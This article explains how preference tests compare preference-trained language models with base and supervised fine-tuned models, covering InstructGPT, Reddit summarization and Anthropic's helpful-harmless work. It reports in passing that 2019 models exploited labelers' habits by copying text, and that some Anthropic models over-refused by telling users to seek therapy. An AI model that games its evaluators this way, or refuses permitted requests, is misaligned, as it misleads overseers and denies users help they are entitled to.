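# Measuring Alignment by Preference: Head-to-Head Tests Against Supervised Fine-Tuned and Base Models

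## What is compared with what in a preference test?

In a preference test, two language models answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The share of these comparisons that the new model wins, over many prompts, is its win rate, and the other model is the baseline. Since 2019, researchers who train language models on human feedback have used the win rate as their main evidence that the training worked. They have also tended to treat it as a measure of alignment, which here means roughly that the model does what its user wants.

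The baseline is usually a version of the tested model saved at an earlier stage of training, so the meaning of a win depends on the training done since then.

### Three models from one line of training

Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A base model only continues text. Fortune (2022) gave the example of a user who asks GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The user may well get more phrases like the request instead of an explanation.

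*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives a milder case. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through all the later training stages, answers in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

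Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an *SFT model*. Paid labelers write example answers to prompts, and the developer continues training the base model on those examples with the same next-token objective. OpenAI did this to GPT-3 when it built InstructGPT, the family of models that set the pattern for later work. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the training set for this stage held about 13,000 prompts. This stage mostly teaches the model the format of responding to a question with an answer. Imitation is limited because each example shows one acceptable answer, token by token, and doesn't show what a worse answer would look like.

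The *preference-trained model* learns from labelers' comparisons of model-written answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe making these comparisons as often easier than writing expert examples. The training signal covers the whole answer and pushes the model away from bad answers as well as toward good ones. Lambert thinks the main effect is on style, broadly including tone, warmth and layout, with a smaller gain in ability.

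The older of the two common ways to train on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It requires a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. This network is trained to give higher scores to the answers labelers preferred. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The language model then writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers.

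Left alone, that loop would chase any quirk the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its SFT starting point. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the model in training. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from that of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price. They give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it has seen, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

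The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other, both relative to a reference model, normally the SFT model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model still imposes the KL constraint implicitly.

Both kinds of fine-tuning took OpenAI far less computing than the original training. The largest SFT model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the largest InstructGPT model 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore suggested that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach by prompting. Lambert accepts this explanation for light fine-tuning but doubts that it fits the largest current models, whose developers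 use a growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning.

### One prompt through the test

OpenAI published some pairs of answers, and one of them works well as a specimen. The prompt, in French, asks for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story requests, also in French: one about a child curious about the games of the gods, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, one about a boy with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT began a story, in which a lost and exhausted frog jumps into a time machine. (OpenAI chose the prompt to make a point but did not choose among the outputs.)

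*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest version of the screen, where a judge sees two responses and chooses one, usually after being asked to pick the more helpful and honest. On OpenAI's more elaborate screen, answers appeared under labels such as "Output A", and the labeler rated each from 1 to 7, then ranked all the answers to that prompt. Any two answers in the ranking give one head-to-head result. Each group used the same kind of screen to collect training data and to evaluate finished models, so the test relies on much the same judgment that the training rewarded.

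The choice is easy for the frog prompt. The story wins, so InstructGPT's tally gets a 1, where a loss would have given it a 0. The tally doesn't show how much better the story was or in what respect. OpenAI collected that kind of detail separately, through the ratings and a list of yes-or-no questions about each answer.

### The win rate as an average

The win rate is the mean of those entries. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the exact version:

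$$\text{win rate}=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(y_0\mid x)}\big[\,p(\ell=1\mid x,y_0,y)\,\big]$$

Reading from the left, we draw a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ from the model under test, and an answer $y_0$ from the baseline. We then take the probability that the judge prefers $y$, which is the event $\ell=1$, and average it over the prompts and answers drawn. Nobody knows the judge's preference probability, so testers estimate the whole expression from actual choices.

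The answers are also random draws. Another of OpenAI's published prompts is a question about what a certain list does in a piece of code. In the printed pair, GPT-3 gives four multiple-choice options and no answer, while InstructGPT gives an explanation that OpenAI concedes is not quite correct. But GPT-3 answers that question about half the time. Suppose the InstructGPT explanation always beats the list of options and beats a real answer half the time. The prompt's expected contribution to InstructGPT's win rate is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, but a single comparison records it as 1 or 0. Judges also add randomness, as OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

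The formula has four ingredients, and Zhang and Ranganath point out that the tester directly specifies three of them, the prompts and the two competitors. The fourth, the preference itself, comes from the setting the tester picks for collecting judgments. A win rate therefore never describes one model alone. For example, OpenAI reports that labelers preferred its largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. That figure can change with a different opponent, different customer prompts, different labelers or different labeling instructions, even if the model stays the same.

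### What the testers meant by alignment

The definition of alignment behind the test comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which describes the problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Four years later, when Jan Leike headed alignment research at OpenAI, the InstructGPT team adopted the phrase. The team included both explicit intentions, such as the instruction in the prompt, and implicit ones, such as the wish for an answer that is true and free of bias or abuse.

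By this standard, a base model is almost bound to fail because of how it is trained. Its objective is to predict the next token on a web page, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls misaligned because following instructions helpfully and safely is a different goal. Leike made the same point to reporters, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Under this definition, responding to a story request with three more story requests was enough for GPT-3 to count as unaligned, even if it had no bad tendencies.

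"Intentions" is too vague a word for labeler instructions, so the InstructGPT team borrowed a definition from Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model attempts the task concisely and asks for information it lacks. An honest model is accurate, including about its own abilities, and calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A harmless model avoids offense and declines to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues admit that all three criteria are partly subjective and that they can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful.

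Only part of this definition went into the win rate directly. OpenAI's researchers made labeler preference their main metric because a prompt's intention is often unclear and someone has to judge it, though the labelers had not written the customers' prompts. They could not measure honesty, since that would mean comparing an output with what the model "believes", so they tested truthfulness on separate question sets. For harm, they first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but found this too speculative and switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class.

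The instructions did bring in the other two criteria. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This difference makes InstructGPT's wins slightly stronger evidence than if the priorities had matched.

None of these groups claimed that their definition was complete. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the definition as pragmatic. It also raises a general concern that the techniques may align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that could appear in subtler situations.

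### What each opponent is there to show

A win over the base model reflects the combined effect of the written examples, the comparisons and the reinforcement learning that came after it. Such a win can therefore be weak evidence about the effect of preferences in particular. On the frog prompt, for example, InstructGPT won by writing a story at all, and a model with only supervised fine-tuning might have done that too.

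A preference-trained model might beat a base model only because it has learned to answer questions. Comparing it with the SFT model rules this out, because the SFT model already answers questions and the preference-trained model started as a copy of it. If judges still prefer the preference-trained model, the credit should go to the preference training.

Results from a recall task, though not a preference test, illustrate how much the choice of baseline can change the measured improvement. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B, an open model with a published checkpoint from every training stage. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT model 58 times, the DPO model 49 and the final model 48. The final model therefore had 146 fewer failures than the base model but only 10 fewer than the SFT model. A judge's preferences need not follow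 recall, and they may well respond more to the later stages. Even so, a comparison with the base model alone cannot show which stage produced the improvement.

The SFT comparison is less clean in practice. OpenAI chose its largest SFT model as the common baseline for convenience, because its performance was near the middle of the models compared. The models it calls InstructGPT also had some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in during reinforcement learning, to limit losses on academic benchmarks, so they differ from the SFT model by slightly more than preference training. The added text seems harmless, as OpenAI found that it did not greatly change labelers' preferences.

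A harder problem is that each training stage starts from the previous checkpoint. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) observes that a single sequence of stages therefore cannot separate what a stage does from what it inherits. The study instead trains models along five different paths, all beginning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compares the results. Most preference tests have only one path, so a win over the SFT model shows what preference training added to that particular model. Preference training could have added more or less if the SFT model had learned from a different set of written examples.

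Recent training sequences have more stages than the classic three. Many now include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, rather than from anyone's preference. In OLMo 2, this stage follows DPO. In Apertus 1.5, another open model, reinforcement learning comes before DPO and a final alignment stage comes after, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). To isolate the effect of preference training in OLMo 2, a tester has to compare the DPO checkpoint, not the released model, with the SFT checkpoint. In Apertus, the tester has to compare the DPO checkpoint with the one from the reinforcement learning stage.

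The terms "base model" and "SFT model" have become less exact. The base model in *Olmo 3* (2025) is the product of pretraining, a midtraining stage and an extension to longer texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that one of the SFT models built on it starts from another SFT model, which had learned to write out its reasoning. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage uses no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the final model near its starting point. Some Olmo 3 variants go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so they have no SFT model to be tested against, only the base model.

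## What did the first tests against supervised and base models find?

Reinforcement learning without an SFT stage predates Olmo 3. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's base model of that year, on human comparisons.

The model had four tasks. In two, it continued a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers from Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

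### GPT-2 in 2019: happy endings and copied summaries

The style tasks needed very little data. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 5,000 comparisons, then tested the trained model on 1,024 new passages, with three labelers voting on each. The labelers preferred it to the model it started from on 88 percent of passages for positive sentiment and 86 percent for description. Quadrupling the data to 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference, as the model trained on less data still won 48 and 47 percent of the time, respectively, against the one trained on more.

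The sentiment model trained on human comparisons also beat a tougher baseline, winning on 77 percent of passages. The team had trained that baseline with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but its reward came from a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Since both models were trained to write happier text, the difference most likely comes from the human comparisons, which apparently captured something about happy stories that a classifier of product reviews misses.

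For summaries, the team collected 60,000 comparisons. The resulting model won these shares of its contests:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96% | 91% |
| SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| SFT model with preference training added | 80% | 74% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The trained model's 97 percent win rate over the SFT model is less impressive than it looks. A rule that prints the first three sentences of the post had the same win rate over the SFT model, and it also beat the trained model.

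The trained model did much the same, copying whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news. The copying was selective, and Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". On Reddit, 28 percent of the model's summaries opened with the first three words of the post, but this fell to 0.2 percent for posts that began with a word like "hi" or "so".

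The labelers had some reason to prefer copied text. They had been told to mark down information that didn't appear in the source, and their instructions didn't mention copying. A sentence copied whole is usually accurate. When the researchers themselves checked 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset, they found that 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the SFT model and 6 and 6 for the base model. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences into false statements.

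The labelers also preferred the copies to summaries written by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were mostly checking for copying because that is quick, and conceded that their quality control had missed this. Wins over the base and SFT models alone would not have revealed the problem. The team warned that judges from the same pool that supplied the training comparisons can show only that the model fits their judgments.

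The results were also noisy. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat one trained on 15,000 in 79 percent of cases, but beat one trained on 30,000 in only 40 percent. It would be odd for more data to hurt that much, and the team attributed the loss to noise, partly from randomness between training runs. A 60 percent win rate from a single run could therefore be luck, though a 97 percent rate is very unlikely to be.

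### Reddit summaries against their own authors

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by an overlapping OpenAI team, reports that labelers considered the 2019 summaries good but the researchers found them "fairly low-quality". The new team set out to fix the labels first.

In 2019, labelers worked while the model was training, so bad labels often went into the reward model before anyone noticed them. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent labelers large batches between training runs. They trained new labelers on examples the researchers had already judged, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. By the end, labelers agreed with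 researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

The team now compared every model's summaries mainly with ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Users often add a short summary to a long post under the label "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The team kept about 123,000 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and held some back for testing.

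Labelers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. An SFT model ten times larger got 43 percent, which is roughly what one would expect from a model trained to imitate both the good and the bad summaries that Reddit users write. The preference-trained model did better than the human summaries even though it had started from the same kind of imitation. A larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still, and its win rate was about 65 percent after a correction for its longer summaries.

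One published example illustrates the differences. A 20-year-old wants tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. His own summary mentions the beach, his fear and the question of what to bring, but calls it a first date after three years in a relationship. The SFT summary says that he met the girl a few days ago and asks what to bring and do, but omits that he has never been on a date before. The preference-trained model's summary includes the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. It omits the girl and ends with "Thanks!", as the post does.

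To see what the labelers were responding to, Stiennon and colleagues also had them rate single summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes:

- *Coverage* is how much of the important information in the post the summary includes.
- *Accuracy* is whether the post supports its statements. One unsupported detail, however small, limits the score to 5.
- *Coherence* is how easy it is to understand on its own.
- *Overall quality* can include anything else the labeler finds important.

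The preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on all four measures, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter version received a 7 for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the SFT model of the same size and 23 percent for the human summaries. This is much better evidence than the 2019 win rates, because the models did better on qualities that the researchers wanted and had defined in advance.

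The comparison is still less fair to supervised fine-tuning than it looks. The SFT models learned from summaries Reddit users had written, while the preference-trained models learned from almost 65,000 comparisons that trained and supervised labelers spent thousands of hours making. If the labelers had spent those hours writing excellent summaries, an SFT model trained on them would probably have improved too, perhaps by a lot. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need such a model, and say that they could not afford to build one. So the result of 61 against 43 percent shows that learning from careful comparisons beats imitating Reddit users, but not that an hour of comparing is more useful than an hour of writing. Their argument for comparisons is about harder tasks, where good examples take rare skill or a very long time to produce.

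#### From Reddit to the news

The team then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarize, without any further training. Their summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made them hard to compare directly, so labelers rated them on the four axes instead. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, and significantly better than the SFT model fine-tuned only on Reddit. Preference training had apparently improved its summarizing in general, not just its summaries of Reddit posts.

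Stiennon and colleagues also used the news articles to revisit the puzzle from 2019. Even with better training, labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary, with average ratings of 6.23 and 5.54. Length accounted for most of the gap, and the researchers estimated that three sentences cut to the summary's length would have scored 5.68. In 20 of the 143 judgments they sampled, the labeler had rated the three sentences at least 3 points higher than the summary, and the labelers' explanations made sense. In 13 of the 20 cases, the summary left out a key point, often because it assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article.

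On Reddit, by contrast, simple copying now did poorly. The 2019 labelers were therefore probably right to be unimpressed by the news summaries but too generous to summaries copied from Reddit posts. Some of the change may also have come from the 2020 team filtering out many of the worst human summaries, which made copying look worse by comparison.

### From one task to whatever customers asked

InstructGPT extended the method from summarization to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into its test interface. Only about 4 percent of the customer prompts used to train the reward model asked for summaries, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Nearly half asked for new text, such as a story, and another 11 percent asked for ideas. About 40 contractors labeled the data. The test prompts came only from customers whose prompts the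 team had not used in training, and no customer could contribute more than 200, so that no heavy user would dominate.

The team trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and compared them with the largest SFT model. InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of these comparisons, even though the SFT model had already learned to follow instructions. It won 85 percent against GPT-3.

OpenAI also chose a competitive SFT model for the comparison. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the written examples, meaning they became worse at predicting examples they hadn't seen. The team trained them for 16 passes anyway, because labelers preferred the resulting outputs, and kept the version that its reward model scored highest.

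The labelers consistently ranked the preference-trained models first, the SFT models second, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt third, and GPT-3 without examples last. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

This resembles the Reddit experiment, but there Stiennon and colleagues' small model beat a much larger model that had also been trained to summarize. The small InstructGPT beat a base model, so much of its win may come from supervised fine-tuning alone.

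The test prompts might have favored InstructGPT, since customers had written them for early models of that family. GPT-3's users tended to phrase requests as text for the model to continue. OpenAI therefore repeated the test on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, though the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

#### Two opponents trained on public tasks

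The tests also included models trained on public datasets, which could help show whether customers' prompts and paid labelers were necessary. By 2022, researchers had assembled large public collections of language tasks with written instructions, including FLAN and T0. OpenAI fine-tuned its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and included the resulting models in the head-to-head comparisons. This was also supervised fine-tuning, but it used far more examples and didn't require anyone to write answers to customers' requests.

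*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78 percent of the time and to T0 79 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points. Against OpenAI's own SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts, FLAN won only 29.8 percent of comparisons and T0 only 26.8 percent.

These numbers reflect differences in training data more than the effect of preferences. FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classifying a text or answering a question with a known answer. Such tasks made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Training on a million of these examples helped less than training on 13,000 that better matched customers' requests. InstructGPT's win over these two models therefore reflects both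 preference training and more suitable examples, and the examples evidently had a large effect.

On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, labelers answering yes-or-no questions reported invented information in 21 percent of InstructGPT's outputs and 41 percent of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits more often, such as a request for two paragraphs or less. However, labelers answered "yes" to most of the questions about harm so rarely that the team could not find a statistically significant difference between models. Ordinary customers apparently seldom asked for anything that would draw out harmful behavior.

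### Separate scores for helpful and harmless

For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to get the model to behave badly, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round of collection produced 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness. This was the only one of these four experiments from outside OpenAI, though Tom Brown and Dario Amodei had also worked on the 2019 study.

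The baseline was a base model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to respond as if its input always began with sample conversations featuring a polite and honest assistant. Anthropic calls this context distillation and found that the resulting model performs much like a plain base model with those conversations in its prompt. A win over this baseline means more than a win over a base model without a prompt, but probably less than a win over a typical SFT model trained on thousands of examples written by labelers.

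To compare two finished models, a worker chatted with both at once. At each turn, both models replied, the worker chose one reply, and the conversation continued from it. Each choice counted as a win for one model unless the worker was unsure, in which case the researchers discarded it. They then converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to 76 percent. Each model received separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

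Preference training raised both scores far more than increasing model size did, which agrees with the OpenAI results. But models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on both kinds of comparison, which were still very helpful. A helpfulness win rate alone would not have shown this difference, which was the most important one between them.

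The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was already present in the reward models. One trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two replies, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful. Larger reward models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data handled the conflict better, possibly because they could distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones before scoring the reply.

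Many of Anthropic's earlier models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to their data collection method. Refusals are easy to learn and hard to beat on harmlessness, and because workers had always chosen the *more* harmful reply, the data contained little information about what an excellent response to a harmful request looks like. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

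#### Fresh comparisons and professional writers

Anthropic also updated its models about once a week so that workers could compare replies from newer and better ones. To check whether this helped, the researchers trained two models with identical settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One set covered only replies from the original baseline model, while the other was an even mixture that included replies from improved models. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Because the two sets were about the same size, the gain came from the quality of the replies being compared rather than from more data. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly found in 2019 that collecting comparisons during training improved summaries, but the practice had also let in bad labels.

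In the most ambitious comparison, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Workers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to the writers' 56 percent of the time, and the helpful-only model's 51 percent of the time. Anthropic rightly advised caution about these results. Many of the writers' prompts were what the researchers called "softball questions", broad and familiar requests that suit a language model. The researchers were confident they could have written many questions on which people would have done better. In one example, about the origin of the word "gaol", the model made subtle mistakes that most readers would not notice without a reference book.

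The two results against the writers also did not fit Anthropic's other rankings of the same models, so the team drew the writers' Elo score as a wide band instead of a line. The team suspected the mismatch arose because the writers' prompts differed too much from the workers' usual conversations. More generally, Elo puts all models on a single scale, which requires the odds of winning to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Anthropic's researchers note that real preferences may not follow this rule.

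OpenAI's figures seem to be an example. Against the SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of the time and the FLAN model won 29.8 percent. Multiplying the odds predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87 percent of the time, but it won 78 percent when labelers compared the two directly. The prompts may have differed between tests, but the gap is about twice the stated margin of error, and a tester who relied on the common baseline would have overestimated InstructGPT's lead.

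## How is a head-to-head comparison designed and scored?

Two teams can compare the same two models and report different win rates without either making a mistake. Before the judging, testers choose the prompts, the models' generation settings, and the judge's instructions. Afterward, they choose how to count undecided cases and whether to adjust for answer length. Any of these choices can change the win rate by several percentage points.

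### Prompts and answers

The prompts should be new to the models, since a model can do well on a prompt from its training data without being better in general. OpenAI tested InstructGPT only on prompts from customers who had none in the training data. This is stricter than splitting the prompts at random, which would put near-copies of training prompts into the test, since a customer may send the same template dozens of times with only the product name changed. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt.

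They set aside a third group of customers for validation, which means choosing between versions of a model before the final test. For example, two of the researchers spent an hour each competing to find the best text to put in front of a prompt so that GPT-3 would follow instructions. The winning text was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on the validation prompts. Using the test prompts for this would have made GPT-3's final results look slightly too good.

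The customer prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, not from customers' finished products. The researchers also told labelers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. InstructGPT's win rate is therefore weak evidence of how it handles confusing requests, which are probably common in ordinary use.

Once the testers have their prompts, they set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance goes into each answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$ and picks token $i$ with probability

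$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the model picks the better one 73 percent of the time at $T=1$ and 88 percent of the time at $T=0.5$. At $T=0$, it always takes the token with the highest score, so it gives the same answer every time.

Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for every model in their final evaluations because it worked better than higher temperatures. This seems fair to the SFT models, since a higher temperature would have made them produce more of the bad summaries they had learned to imitate. But people often use chatbots at higher temperatures, where the gap between the models could be larger.

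### What the judge sees and is told

Testers hide the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers, but labelers can still sometimes identify a model by its style. A labeler who has read a few hundred GPT-3 outputs could probably recognize one by the way it continues the prompt instead of responding to it.

Shuffling the order of the answers protects against a judge who favors whichever comes first. Suppose that on 30 of 100 prompts the two answers are so close that the judge takes the first. The new model's answer comes first on about half of those, so it wins about 15. Neither model gets an unfair lead, but the win rate is closer to 50 percent than it would be on the other 70 prompts alone. Testers can instead show each pair twice, once in each order, which reveals the undecided cases but doubles the work. They mostly do this when the judge is a language model, since language models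 tend to favor one position.

The instructions define what "better" means. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers to apply that standard because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The InstructGPT labelers had a vaguer task because they had to work out what an unknown customer had wanted.

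A model's win rate can change with what the judge is asked to compare. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SFT model with each of ten reward models and compared each resulting model with the original. They computed a separate win rate for each of six qualities, including correctness, coherence and verbosity. When a judge is asked only which response is better overall, the judge decides how much each quality matters.

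The qualities conflict fairly often. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of model-written answers, includes separate judgments of each answer's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that in nearly 30 percent of its samples, the better answer on one quality was not the better answer overall. They attribute these conflicts mainly to noisy data rather than to real trade-offs. That is probably true of many cases but not all, since an answer that honestly admits ignorance can be less helpful than a good guess. Instructions that put one quality first could therefore change the winner in a considerable share of pairs.

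### Comparisons or ratings

Labelers can also rate each answer on its own, for example from 1 to 7, and the testers can then compare the models' average ratings. The main argument for head-to-head comparisons is that labelers don't need a common scale. One labeler may give an answer a 5 and another a 6, but they can still agree that it is better than the alternative. A labeler may also give two answers the same rating but have a clear favorite if forced to choose. Zhang and colleagues mention this inaccuracy as a weakness of ratings with only a few possible values.

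Unlike comparisons, ratings show how good the answers are and how far apart they are. A comparison gives the same result whether the winner is excellent or just the better of two useless answers.

The two methods can also disagree about which model is better, even if every labeler is perfectly consistent. Suppose model A gets a 6 and model B gets a 5 on 60 of 100 prompts. On the other 40, A fails badly and gets a 2, while B gets a 6. Model A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, but its average rating is 4.4 and B's is 5.4. Most users would probably be better off with B.

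OpenAI's results for InstructGPT contain a milder case. On the 1-to-7 scale, the FLAN model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language tasks, scored about the same as GPT-3 with the competition's winning text in front of each prompt. But in direct comparisons with InstructGPT, labelers chose GPT-3 with that text 29 percent of the time and the FLAN model 22 percent of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin for the difference is nearly 6 points, and the gap of 7 is only just outside it. The two results are compatible, since neither model came close to InstructGPT, but a tester with only the ratings would have considered the two models equal.

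Training also provides indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same UltraFeedback pairs. In the first run, the winner of each pair was the answer that the dataset's overall preference favored, and in the second, it was the answer with the higher average rating across the four qualities. When an automated judge compared both models with GPT-4, the first won 14.4 percent of the time and the second won 16.6 percent, so the two ways of labeling must have picked different winners often enough to affect the model. On a second dataset, HelpSteer, the win rates were 5.8 and 6.2 percent, which are too close to mean much.

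Many testers collect both kinds of judgment, which agreed in the Reddit experiments.

### One judgment per pair or several

Labelers agree only about 73 percent of the time, so a single judgment is fairly noisy. A vote among three labelers, as in the 2019 style tasks, reduces this noise.

A simple model shows how much voting can help. Suppose that each labeler independently picks the answer most labelers would prefer with probability $q$. Two labelers then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, and an agreement rate of 73 percent implies that $q$ is about 0.84. The majority of three labelers picks the generally preferred answer with probability

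$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)\approx 0.93$$

Suppose that most labelers would prefer the new model's answer on 65 percent of prompts. With one labeler per pair, the expected win rate is 0.65 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.16, or about 60 percent. With a majority vote of three, it is about 63 percent. Voting therefore raises the winner's win rate without any change in the models, so results from three labelers aren't directly comparable with results from one. In practice, the effect is probably smaller, because labelers disagree mostly about close pairs, where voting changes the expected result little.

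Testers with a fixed budget usually learn more from adding prompts than from adding votes per prompt. In the same example, 2,400 judgments could cover 800 prompts three times or 2,400 prompts once. The new model's win rate is about 7 standard errors above 50 percent in the first design and about 10 in the second. Repeated votes are more useful when testers want to know which answer is better on a particular prompt.

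### Counting ties

Suppose that a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. The new model wins 45 of them both times and loses 25 both times. On the remaining 30, the judge's choice flips when the order changes. There are at least three ways to turn these results into a win rate:

| Rule | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each flip | (45 + 15) / 100 | 60% |
| Discard the flips | 45 / 70 | 64% |
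| Count clear wins only | 45 / 100 | 45% |

A tester who showed each pair once in random order would expect the same result as half-credit scoring gives, since the new model would win about half of the 30 undecided pairs. The half-credit result always lies between 50 percent and the result with flips discarded. The gap between the two results widens as the number of flips grows.

The rule that counts only clear wins is the easiest to misread. Under this rule, the new model beats the baseline by 45 percent to 25 percent, but a reader who doesn't know the rule could see 45 percent and think the new model lost.

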